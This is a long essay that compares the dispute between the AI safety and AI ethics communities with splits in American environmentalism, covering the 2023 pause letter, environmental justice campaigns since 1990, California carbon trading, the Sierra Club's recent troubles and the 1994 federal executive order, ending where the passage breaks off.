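# Splits in other reform movements as evidence about the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

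## The AI divide and the comparisons drawn with other movements

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry mainly about catastrophe, such as an advanced system that escapes human control or helps someone kill on a very large scale. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about credit or policing, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers. Many members of the two communities distrust each other, though an outsider would expect them to be allies. Both members and onlookers have tried to explain this distrust by pointing to older reform movements, above all environmentalism.

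The boundary between the AI safety and AI ethics communities is not sharp. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis". He wants to retire the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the critical systems within years. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) also dislike these labels, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and "near-term" can make the people who fight them sound short-sighted. They object to "safety" and "ethics" as well, since biased policing software is a safety issue for the people it affects and concern for future generations is an ethical position.

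### Where the two communities came from

AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society shapes science and technology. AI safety has older roots in control theory, where mid-twentieth-century writers asked how to keep a machine to its makers' purposes. But according to Bristow and colleagues, its current members come largely from a community that formed around existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In many cases, the two groups had never really dealt with each other.

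*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formal start of both fields to the mid-2010s. AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to do documented damage, and it focused on the experience of affected communities. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018. AI safety took its view of the danger from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its founders believed that a small group of very clever people could save the world, and that they should work quietly to avoid setting off a race. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) made their concerns public and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. The two communities therefore differed in status from the beginning, because AI safety addressed engineers and founders while AI ethics spoke for the people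 affected by what they built.

### The quarrel of 2023

The bad feeling predated the public row. In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper described two deeply divided factions. That November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist on leave at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned, as Häggström recounts, that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts of Judea in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*.

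The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risk, had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, who wanted no part in the campaign. Their reply, published on 31 March by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), agrees with the letter more than its reputation suggests. They supported several of the recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, and had already proposed them themselves. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures. In a passage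 that Axbom (2023) reproduced on his blog, they added that they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization". Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put it more bluntly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Within about ten days of the letter's date, the critics had raised questions about what AI can do, whom to blame, funding, and who has the privilege of ignoring current harms. The quarrel is hard to explain because it combines all of these issues.

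A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response published the next day, argued that whatever a rogue system might do, a reckless or malicious person using AI would probably do much sooner. Other critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm, which became known as the distraction argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) name Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those who made this argument in the press.

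Häggström set out to describe two camps accusing each other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". He is a party to the dispute and relies on his own reading, though the finding at least went against what he expected. Bristow and colleagues also record slights by people in AI safety, such as dismissing bias and discrimination as "pet issues" or as a cover for arguments about status.

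As of 2026, AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call the divide persistent and place 95.4 percent of the research papers they sorted under "disengagement", though this count may not capture a quarrel that happens largely on social media. Bo and colleagues still write of "two dominant yet divisive camps". The two camps now have a common meeting place, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose 2026 conference drew both technical safety researchers and the kind of people who attend FAccT. The wider argument about AI has also gained a third party, the "accelerationists". Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) places them at one pole and describes them as wanting AI to advance as fast as possible and regarding safety concerns as overblown.

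### Climate researchers, geothermal engineers and environmentalists

The best-known comparison comes from Piper (2022), who pointed out in her Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that scientists who study the present effects of warming "don't tend to bitterly condemn" those who study its long-term effects. Nor do people who model worst cases tell colleagues who work on heat waves that they are wasting their time. She could easily imagine an AI field like that and thought it would be healthier. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, people who worry about extinction from AI often draw the same parallel and ask whether work on future climate harm is supposed to be a distraction too.

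Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, wrote that the AI debate felt as if geothermal engineers were angry at carbon-capture scientists, when there was plainly room for both. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and stands nearer to AI safety, cites the remark in his essay *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023). He was not satisfied with it, because Krier had offered no evidence that the two AI camps leave each other room, just as the other side had offered none that they do not.

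Grunewald raised a more basic objection to the environmental parallel. He argued that hardly any environmentalists care about present damage but not future damage, and that those few do complain that climate change takes all the attention. Mainstream climate researchers accept that the more speculative harms matter, whereas a large group of people in AI care about present harms and do not believe in the speculative ones. If that is right, climate scientists get along because they agree about the danger, so their example is not evidence about whether the AI ethicists' fear of losing attention is mistaken.

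Grunewald then considered a harder case, air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and shares its main source with climate change. Santosh Harish, whose interview Grunewald cites, thought the climate campaign had not drawn effort away from air pollution, since rich countries took up climate change after they had brought their air pollution under some control and poor countries had never forgotten theirs. Grunewald did not treat that as settled. Exposure to air pollution could have fallen even if climate change was a distraction, so one has to look at the details of each case.

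The same objection applies to Krier's engineers, who disagree about tools but share a diagnosis. Piper's parallel has a second weakness, which Grunewald did not mention. She compared researchers within one science, who share data and journals, but AI safety and AI ethics are also movements that lobby, raise money and compete for governments' attention. Climate politics has had bitter quarrels at that level, over adaptation to warming and over who should pay for the damage. Aaronson's joke about the Judean fronts errs in the other direction, because the film's fronts hate each other for being nearly identical, which AI safety and AI ethics have never been.

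### Identity or disagreement

Most of these comparisons rest on the identity explanation, which holds that the rift comes mainly from group belonging and status, and that the arguments about facts and values follow from the rift. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, said outright that the pause letter had revealed a "nascent, identity-based conflict". The 2024 version referred more cautiously to an "apparent conflict" between two groups.

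When a government acts on a warning about extinction, it lends credibility to the people who gave the warning, including on other subjects, and their critics lose standing. A critic can therefore have reason to oppose a measure that would not harm her own cause, because of who would get the credit for it.

Each side attributes the other's views to its members' backgrounds or psychology. In the AI ethics account, which Bristow and colleagues summarise, AI safety consists mostly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who fear extinction because it is the only AI harm that would reach them. On the AI safety side, Häggström finds the ethicists' replies to the case for existential risk so weak that he looks for psychological reasons why they persist in them. Both accounts infer the opponents' motives from their supposed error, so neither helps a reader who has not yet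 decided which side is wrong.

The rival explanation is that the two sides disagree on substance. Bristow and colleagues attribute the divide partly to disagreement about how likely AI systems that nobody can control are. AI safety researchers generally think such systems will be possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. AI safety researchers also lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future people, while AI ethics researchers give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Grunewald attributes the divide almost entirely to the difference in probabilities. He argues that the dispute over distraction would end if the sides agreed on how big the risks are.

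The two explanations can both be partly true. Bristow and colleagues suspect that background and relative privilege partly explain the difference in values, so a person's social position may shape her beliefs, which then determine the side she takes. The explanations lead to different predictions about whether a person's social position is still related to her side once her beliefs are known.

If identity drives the rift, race, sex, discipline or employer should help predict which camp people join, even among those who give the same odds of catastrophe and hold the same values. If disagreement drives it, those facts should add little once people's beliefs are known. Single cases are suggestive at best. Clegg, an executive of a very large technology company, made the same argument as Gebru, one of the industry's sharpest critics. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, the AI researcher Sam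 Bowman signed the extinction statement and also works on reducing algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference.

The explanations also differ on what should happen as the two sides recruit more of the same kinds of people. A rift over identity should fade, while one over facts or values should continue. AI safety offers a small test, because people whom critics describe as all of a kind disagree with one another. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, distinguishes an "Orthodox" branch, which tends to believe that a few elite engineers will decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, from a "Reform" branch that does not. More recently, in the comments under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one participant welcomed the break-up of an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who do not. Blog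 posts and comments are thin evidence, but these suggest that a group can split without dividing along demographic lines.

The remaining test is when joint work begins. If disagreement caused the split, joint work should begin after the sides come to agree on the facts, even if the same people are still in charge. If identity caused it, joint work should begin after the membership or leadership changes, even if nobody has changed their mind. These changes often happen together because new people bring new beliefs, so only a dated record can show which came first.

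### Boundaries, frames and money

Sociologists have named several processes that can produce a rift without either side planning one. One is "boundary work", Thomas Gieryn's 1983 term for scientists' efforts to distinguish their work from what they want the public to see as inferior. His chief example was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who praised science as practical when contrasting it with religion and as pure when contrasting it with engineering. In the AI dispute, an article in Scientific American dismissed the research reports that AI labs cite on existential risk as "pseudoscientific". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that some AI safety people similarly set aside AI ethics as "non-technical". Boundary work matters for the identity explanation because it turns a dispute about a claim into a dispute about who is entitled to make claims.

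A frame dispute is a quarrel inside a movement over what the problem is, who is to blame and what to do. Robert Benford developed the idea in a study of nuclear disarmament groups. The dispute over the pause letter fits this pattern, although it was between two communities. Both the Future of Life Institute and DAIR wanted watermarks. The institute saw the problem as a race towards systems too powerful to control, while DAIR was concerned with what companies were already doing and called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Agreeing on a measure did not bring the two together, because each would have had to accept the other's reason for it.

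Competition for resources needs no difference of outlook at all. Mayer Zald and John McCarthy, who analysed movements much as economists analyse firms, called the organisations that pursue one broad goal a "social movement industry", and expected them to compete harder as money and support became scarce. The complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", which Häggström takes from the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, is of this kind. Häggström also shows what would have to be true for it to hold. Let A be the attention that goes to AI safety, B the attention that goes to AI ethics, and C the total for both. Then any change obeys

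ΔB = ΔC − ΔA.

AI ethics loses attention only if total attention to the dangers of AI grows by less than attention to AI safety does. If the total is fixed, AI ethics loses as much as AI safety gains. But if alarm about extinction leads editors to run fifteen more articles a week about the dangers of AI, and ten of them are about extinction, AI ethics gains the other five. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and Grunewald's figures on web searches and grants for 2023 gave no clear sign of a general loss for AI ethics.

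How the sides began also matters. In a schism, one organisation or movement breaks in two, as American labour did in the 1930s, when unions that wanted to organise whole industries left the craft-minded American Federation of Labor and formed the rival CIO. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI safety and AI ethics instead began separately and met later over a shared subject. After a schism, people have former colleagues on the other side, old grievances, and a memory of unity that someone can appeal to. Groups with separate origins have none of these and must build their ties from scratch. A movement that reunited after a schism is therefore weaker evidence about AI than a case in which groups that began separately learned to work together.

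### What to ask of each case

Comparisons between movements are easy to get wrong, because anyone can pick the one that suits their argument. Asking the same four questions about every case partly guards against this.

1. Were the sides ever one movement? The answer separates schisms from separate origins.
2. Which demographic and status lines divided them? Demographic lines follow race, sex, class, age or nationality. Status lines follow credentials, money or access to decision-makers, and the two often coincide.
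3. What did they disagree about apart from those lines? A case in which people of different backgrounds also held different beliefs cannot by itself decide between the two explanations.
4. What changed the relation, and how do we know? Leaders like to credit their own goodwill, so dated letters, budgets, staff lists and board minutes are worth more than memoirs.

"Healing" here means a documented change from conflict to one of the relations in the top four rows of the table. The term needs a definition because it could otherwise cover anything from posing for a joint photograph to sharing a budget.

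| Relation | What the two sides do | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Form one organisation with one leadership and one budget | Merger agreement, common accounts |
| Joint work | Stay separate but run projects together and share money or decisions | Joint budgets, shared staff or boards |
| Shared demands | Ask governments or companies for the same measures, each at its own expense | Joint letters, matching proposals |
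| Accepted division of labour | Keep to their own subjects and treat the other's work as legitimate | Public statements, referrals, an end to attacks |
| Absorption | One side adopts the other's language or demands and keeps the money and decisions to itself | New wording beside unchanged budgets and boards |

The American labour federations merged in 1955, some two decades after they parted. Few rifts end so completely, and partial reconciliation is harder to recognise. Two groups may share a demand long before they act on it together. Writers in TIME proposed independent audits of AI labs as a check both on bias in facial recognition and on systems that might subvert human control. The two communities could ask for such audits jointly, but the proposal does not show that they have. A shared conference is little better as evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe meetings at which each community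 states its priorities on its own panel and nobody discusses the disagreement. They warn that dividing the work neatly between the two fields can leave problems that belong to both with no one to work on them.

Absorption is the easiest to mistake for healing, because the public conflict may die down while the weaker side gains no money or decision-making power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that people in either AI community can invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" and carry on with the same methods and priorities. An organisation's grants, hiring and board membership might reveal this, but its mission statement will not.

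## Environmental justice and the large conservation groups

American environmentalism is divided between large conservation organisations and groups that fight pollution in poor and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood groups call their cause environmental justice. Like AI safety and AI ethics, the two sides were never one movement. They met in the 1980s, quarrelled openly in 1990 and published a common climate programme in 2019. Most of these steps can be dated from their letters and policy papers.

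### Two beginnings

The conservation side is older. The Sierra Club dates from 1892, and for about sixty years it worked almost entirely on enjoying and protecting public land, according to Karpf (2025), a scholar of social movements who sits on its board. Groups that relied on lawyers and scientists, such as the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 1967 and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in 1970, joined it later. Friction over priorities began early. In 1970 Black students at San Jose State College picketed an Earth Week event for which a student group had bought a new car for $2,500 to bury it. They thought the money should have gone to relieving poverty. In the following months the Sierra Club asked its members whether it should take up social justice, and only 15 percent were strongly in favour, according to Pearson's *Green Groups Still Mostly White, Diversity Study Finds*.

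Environmental justice grew out of civil-rights and neighbourhood organising. Most accounts begin in Warren County, North Carolina, where state officials decided in 1979 to bury soil contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals. The county was 60 percent Black, compared with 22 percent for the state, and was among the state's poorest, according to the University of North Carolina's Exchange Project (2018). At first, the residents' group wanted to protect its own community's health. After three years of pressure and lawsuits failed, the residents turned in 1982 to religious leaders with experience of civil-rights protest, according to UNC Libraries. The campaign then widened to poor and minority communities everywhere. The state built the landfill despite protests at which police arrested more than 500 demonstrators.

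A federal judge found "not one shred of evidence" that race had motivated any official in the affair. But a federal audit in 1983 found four hazardous-waste landfills of this kind in eight southeastern states, three of them in mostly Black communities. In 1987 the United Church of Christ published a national study in which race predicted the location of hazardous-waste sites better than income did. Sullivan (1993), in *Environmental Justice*, suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it: affluent residents, some of them environmentalists, kept polluting sites away from their own towns and from scenic countryside, and officials then chose places whose residents had less power to object. If that is right, the conservation movement's local victories increased pollution in the neighbourhoods of some people who later criticised the movement.

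The two sides had some contact before 1990. In 1988 tenant organisers on the Gulf Coast took a busload of mostly Black tenants, and some environmentalists, to a regional environmental assembly in Atlanta. The assembly did not put environmental racism on its agenda. But the organisers went on to collaborate with Greenpeace, an oil and chemical workers' union and a Louisiana environmental network, according to their own account in Facing South's *Tenants and Toxics* (1993).

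### The letters of 1990

On 16 March 1990 the Southwest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to the heads of the national organisations known as the "Group of Ten". These included the Sierra Club, the NRDC, the EDF, the National Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation. About 100 people signed, among them clergy, tribal leaders, union officials and academics. Black activists in the South had sent a similar challenge shortly before.

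Much of the letter is about particular cases in which protecting nature came at the expense of people who had not been asked. The signatories complained that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a 1987 law creating a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral holdings. They accused Audubon and others of opposing sheep grazing on two state wildlife areas, where a Chicano development project needed the pasture because tourism companies were taking over private land. They also objected to debt-for-nature swaps, in which a poor country hands land to conservation groups and creditors cancel part of its debt.

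The signatories then listed corporate donors to the Group of Ten, including Exxon, Dow Chemical, DuPont and Waste Management, and argued that organisations answerable to known polluters could not represent the people those companies had harmed.

In the demand that became famous, the signatories told the ten organisations to cease operations in communities of color within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up "between 35-40 percent of your entire staff". They wanted these people hired at every level, and asked for a list of existing non-white staff with their job class and salary range. They also wanted fundraising there to stop within 60 days, until the organisations had met with representatives the signatories would choose. The president of the Wilderness Society told the Los Angeles Times that spring that five of his 130 professional employees belonged to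 minorities. The paper's report, *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, adds that some small groups were jealous of the large ones for getting "all the attention and the money".

Many recipients read the letter as a request for inclusion. Twenty years later Michael Leon Guerrero, who had worked at the Southwest Organizing Project, wrote in *Letter of intent* that people of color had called on environmentalists to join a broader struggle for economic, social and environmental justice, not asked to be included in the environmentalists' agenda. Richard Moore, the project's co-director and a signatory of the letter, had made a similar point at the time. In May 1990 he and other organisers wrote on behalf of the new Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice (1990) that people of color had long fought over pesticides and workplace safety, and that the environmental movement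 had separated itself from those struggles. But the letter also set a hiring quota, so the recipients who read it as a request for inclusion were partly right.

The May letter helps separate identity from disagreement. Moore and his colleagues sent it to friendlier organisations, including Greenpeace, which they thanked for its past support. Yet they asked more of these organisations than they had of the Group of Ten, demanding that people of color make up half of the staff and the board within a year. So agreement on policy did not settle who should hold the jobs and make the decisions. The organisers' reason was practical. They said the new people must be "accountable to the interests of Third World communities" and not tokens. They treated representation as a way to control policy, so the identity and disagreement explanations partly overlap here.

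The two sides also disagreed about what counted as an environmental issue. Moore told High Country News that when he raised contaminated groundwater, uranium mining and sewage plants with the organisers of Earth Day, they said these issues were not relevant. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, although the boundary was drawn around a subject rather than a science. Moore responded by defining the environment as where people live, work, play, pray and go to school.

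### The summit of 1991 and what followed

The replies were milder than the accusations. Fred Krupp, president of the EDF, later called the letter important and timely but said the demand to stop operating ignored his organisation's good relations with communities. Michael Fischer, then director of the Sierra Club, recalled irritation and resentment. He had fasted with the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez and thought the charges applied to the club but not to him. He was already trying to persuade a reluctant board to fund communities of color fighting toxic dumps. One board member, trembling with anger, had told him he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Fischer was losing the argument within the club, and he came to see the letter as a way to strengthen his case.

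In October 1991 between 600 and 700 activists met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. The civil-rights leader Benjamin Chavis, whose church commission sponsored it, reported in *"Environmental justice movement" gains national strength* that the delegates had declared themselves "a new movement". The summit also adopted 17 Principles of Environmental Justice. Fischer and John Adams, the head of the NRDC, sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to respond. Fischer promised to make environmental justice an integral part of the Sierra Club. Chavis told the Los Angeles Times in *The Eco-War Hits the Streets of the Inner City* (1991) that a movement had to include everyone to be strong and should not divide into one for white people and one for people of color.

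In 1996, a smaller meeting of environmental justice groups and national environmental organisations in Jemez, New Mexico, produced six rules for working together, the Jemez Principles for Democratic Organizing. Participants are meant to be inclusive, organise from the bottom up, let people speak for themselves, work in solidarity, build just relationships and change themselves. The principles cover conduct and not environmental policy, so they were easy to accept, but two groups could follow all six and still disagree about a law.

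The best-documented change of the 1990s was at the Sierra Club. At its centenary in 1992, Fischer called for a "friendly takeover" by people of color and said that environmental justice must be the club's primary goal in its second century. He left the same year. The club hired its first environmental justice organiser in 1992, and by 2010 it had 12, with an annual budget of about $1 million. That equalled a little over one percent of the club's 2008 revenue, which High Country News puts at $87.4 million. Fischer credited the letter for these staff, but the programme was closer to a new department than to the takeover he had called for. The other recipients reported partnerships, urban nature centres and diversity programmes, one of which had ended in 2003.

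People who shared an interest in justice could still take opposite sides in a local dispute. In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted to ban the Sierra Club, the NRDC and two other groups from Hopi land as a symbolic protest, because they had helped to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. Yet many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo. Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, objected to the Sierra Club's new work for a different reason. He thought that very little money went to wilderness compared with human problems, and that the situation was so dire that ecosystems had to come before people. That disagreement is about values, and changing the membership of either side would not resolve it.

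### Carbon trading in California

The dispute over carbon trading shows most clearly that the sides disagreed about policy. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to companies that cannot. Economists like it because it reaches a given total at the lowest cost, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted.

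It does matter to people who live next to a refinery, because the equipment that releases carbon dioxide often releases soot and other harmful pollutants too. Suppose that two refineries emit 100 units each and that the state issues 80 permits to each, for a total of 160. The refinery in a prosperous suburb modernises, cuts its emissions to 50 and sells its 30 spare permits. The refinery in a poor neighbourhood buys them and raises its emissions to 110:

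50 + 110 = 160.

The cap has held, and total emissions have fallen by a fifth, but the people in the poor neighbourhood breathe dirtier air than before. Offsets add to the problem because they let a company pay for a reduction somewhere else, such as in a forest, instead of cutting its own emissions.

California had this argument over AB 32, its 2006 climate law, which required the state to return to its 1990 level of emissions by 2020. The NRDC and the EDF, two recipients of the 1990 letter, had sponsored the bill. The law provided for an advisory committee on environmental justice, which advised against emissions trading. The state's Air Resources Board chose trading anyway, and in 2009 several community groups sued, including the Association of Irritated Residents, from the heavily polluted San Joaquin Valley. In 2011 a San Francisco judge ruled that the board had not properly examined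 alternatives such as a carbon tax. The board added the missing analysis and kept its market, and companies had to comply from 2013.

Both sides wanted emissions to fall, and both could have accepted the arithmetic above. They disagreed about whether a climate law must also clean the air in the most polluted places, and about how far to trust companies to choose where to cut emissions. A person's answer may well depend on where they live, which is often tied to income and race. But a family beside a refinery would have a material interest in the outcome even if everyone at the environmental organisations shared its background.

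The sides did not divide strictly along demographic lines either. Friends of the Earth, another of the ten recipients, opposed the federal climate bill before Congress around 2010. Its retired president Brent Blackwelder said that the bill perpetuated "toxic hot spots" and allowed people to "buy indulgences" in the form of offset credits of uncertain worth. Friends of the Earth had been accused in 1990 of excluding people of color, but it had come to share the environmental justice position on carbon markets, while the EDF and the NRDC had backed a law that led to a carbon market.

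### The climate platform

Organised efforts to repair the split at the national level began in October 2018, when the Center for Earth, Energy and Democracy, an environmental justice group, joined the NRDC and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, to launch a Climate Forum. Its participants wanted to build trust and find policies that both sides could support before the 2020 presidential election. The Equitable and Just National Climate Platform lists their working assumptions, including that they could find "areas of alignment" and jointly support a few policies. They did not claim to agree on everything. They used the Jemez Principles and the 1991 principles as guides.

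In July 2019 the forum published the Equitable and Just National Climate Platform. In a statement that day, *Advancing Bold Equitable and Just Climate Action*, NRDC admitted that major environmental groups, "including NRDC", had not done enough to include the most affected communities in their policy work and legal battles. The participants also promised to raise money for environmental justice groups so they could take part in national policy. By the definitions used earlier, the platform is a clear case of shared demands. Regular meetings and a joint strategy brought it close to joint work, but a promise to raise money is weaker evidence than a budget showing that the money arrived.

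By June 2026 the coalition had renamed its programme the Platform for a Just Climate and counted more than 300 signatory organisations. Besides lower carbon emissions, the signatories call for less toxic pollution in the places that have most of it, affordable energy, clean water, protection against displacement, and investment in public transport. The platform still does not settle the argument about carbon trading. In the Equitable and Just National Climate Platform's *Our Platform*, the signatories say that they "understand that there are EJ concerns" about trading, because it does not guarantee reductions in the most burdened communities and can allow increases there. They favour policies that rely heavily on regulation rather than markets, but expect to need a combination of tools. They do not reject carbon markets outright, so organisations that support trading can sign alongside those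 that have sued to stop it. The signatories acknowledge that they have "remaining differences" to work through.

The list of signatories gives a rough measure of how widely relations were repaired. It includes seven of the ten organisations that received the 1990 letter. The Sierra Club, its former legal arm Earthjustice, and the NRDC belong to the core coalition, along with 11 environmental justice groups. The other three recipients, the National Audubon Society, the EDF and the Izaak Walton League, did not sign. The EDF's decades of promoting emissions trading may be one reason it stayed away, but its absence does not prove this. Among the environmental justice groups, Tucsonians for a Clean Environment and the West County Toxics Coalition signed, and people from both groups had also signed the 1990 letter.

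Neither policy nor identity fully explains this sequence. The participants began working together without first agreeing on carbon markets, and they kept arguing about markets even after the new hiring and the apologies. The coming election also gave them a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to policy or identity. Twenty-eight years after the summit, they found a way to put their disagreement in writing and keep working together despite it.

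### The Sierra Club after 2019

Some critics think the repair did serious damage, and the Sierra Club is their main example. In *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, a New York Times report from November 2025, Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) wrote that the club gave up its singular focus on climate change for a broader agenda, and that the internal strife that followed weakened it. The club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. It had gone through three rounds of layoffs since 2022 as it tried to close a projected deficit of $40 million. The board had also dismissed the executive director, Ben Jealous, a former president of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation.

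The club's agenda had widened. In June 2022 the board endorsed reproductive health care for all and dropped an older policy on population, as the Sierra Club (2022) announced. Staff and members also argued about police violence, the Middle East, and the language that colleagues should use. These subjects differ from the landfills and grazing rights of 1990, so even if they harmed the club, that would not show that environmental justice had harmed it.

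The membership figure is weaker than it looks. A loss of 60 percent from four million leaves 1.6 million. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, the club's new director, Blackford (2025), put the number of members and supporters at 3.38 million, including active email lists, and said that the club had changed how it counts them. In the Times itself, Gelles (2023) had reported "more than a million members and supporters" in January 2023. These numbers probably count different things, since otherwise the club would have collapsed and then more than doubled within three years. Nobody can calculate a rate of decline from them.

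Blackford also had a fair point about money. Donations reached a record in 2019 because of a capital campaign, and accounting rules required the club to book multi-year gifts all at once, so later years look poor by comparison. She said the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. The reporters had found $3.6 million in federal campaign donations in 2020 and none in 2024. She replied that the club had spent $1.5 million on politics in the 2024 cycle, which is still less than half the 2020 figure, if the two are comparable. Her letter did not dispute the layoffs or the projected deficit.

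Karpf, who had returned to the board in May 2024, offered other causes. Donors and volunteers had rushed to environmental groups during Donald Trump's first term, but his second term was less of a shock and threatened many other things they cared about. The pandemic especially damaged volunteer-run organisations, because video calls replaced the meetings where people had learned to trust one another. He thought this explained more than half of the club's loss of cohesion. He also named some ordinary management decisions, including higher salaries before the pandemic and a clumsy new complaints procedure. In his view, the reporters had mistaken workplace reforms for a change in what the club campaigned on.

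Karpf added that the club had survived such quarrels before. In the 1960s one director thought it was losing focus by taking up pesticides, and dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made them a public issue, as "some woman who is not a scientist". In the late 1990s the club considered campaigning for limits on immigration. Its members voted the idea down, but the debate offended civil-rights groups, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Charges of racial insensitivity beset environmentalists*. Karpf is defending an organisation he helps govern, and his estimate for the pandemic is only an impression. But unlike a general complaint about social justice, his account explains why trouble came in the 2020s.

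In February 2026 Blackford told Semafor that she "adamantly disagrees" that the club had become distracted, and said membership was rising again. She defended the justice agenda on practical grounds, arguing that most coal plants are in low-income communities and communities of color, and that a club with good relations and local chapters there can find members with legal standing to sue almost anywhere. McDonnell (2026), who interviewed her for *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*, was not fully persuaded. He thought the club had often policed its members' words when it should have been closing coal plants. He also reported that many environmental groups were short of money because small donations had dried up, the government had cut their funding, large donors had changed priorities and lawsuits had become expensive.

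The timing is evidence against the broad version of the charge. The club had employed environmental justice organisers since 1992, and in 2019 it reported four million members and supporters and its highest donations ever. Trump's first term helped to bring in those supporters, so the peak does not show that the justice work attracted them, but the work plainly did not keep them away. A more plausible, narrower charge is that the club lost time, staff and goodwill to quarrels after 2019 over language, workplace conduct and distant political questions. Testing even that would require membership counts based on a single definition, people's reasons for leaving, and the same figures for organisations that kept a narrower agenda. McDonnell's survey of the wider movement gives no figures by group. Until someone collects them, the club's troubles are poor evidence of how much taking up environmental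 justice harms a conservation group.

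## Environmental justice in US federal policy

The federal government took up environmental justice in the early 1990s, long before the large conservation groups agreed on a common programme with its advocates in 2019. The audits, budgets and court rulings that followed help show whether official recognition heals a rift or only changes who controls money and decisions.

### The order of 1994

In 1990 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formed a working group to study whether minority and low-income communities faced more environmental risk than others. In 1992 the group reported that these communities did. That November the EPA opened an Office of Environmental Equity, which it renamed the Office of Environmental Justice in 1994.

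On 11 February 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which required each federal agency to make environmental justice part of its mission by identifying and addressing the "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its programmes on minority and low-income populations. Agencies also had to write a strategy and open their decisions to a wider range of people. But they had to do this only as far as was practicable and existing law allowed. Under its final provisions, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994), the order served only to improve "the internal management of the executive branch" and created no right or benefit, so residents who thought an agency had ignored the order could not sue under it.

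### What the order achieved

Ten years later, *EPA Needs to Consistently Implement the Intent of the Executive Order* (2004), a report by the agency's own inspector general, found that the EPA had not fully implemented the order. The inspector general also found that headquarters had never defined a minority or low-income community, or said what "disproportionately" meant, and that regional offices made up their own rules. When the auditors applied three regions' rules to the same city, they got very different protected populations.

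The auditors had set out to investigate a complaint, like the one in California, that trading pollution credits moved emissions from wealthy areas to poor and minority ones. They could not easily check this because the regions disagreed on which neighbourhoods counted as poor or minority, so the auditors examined the definitions first.

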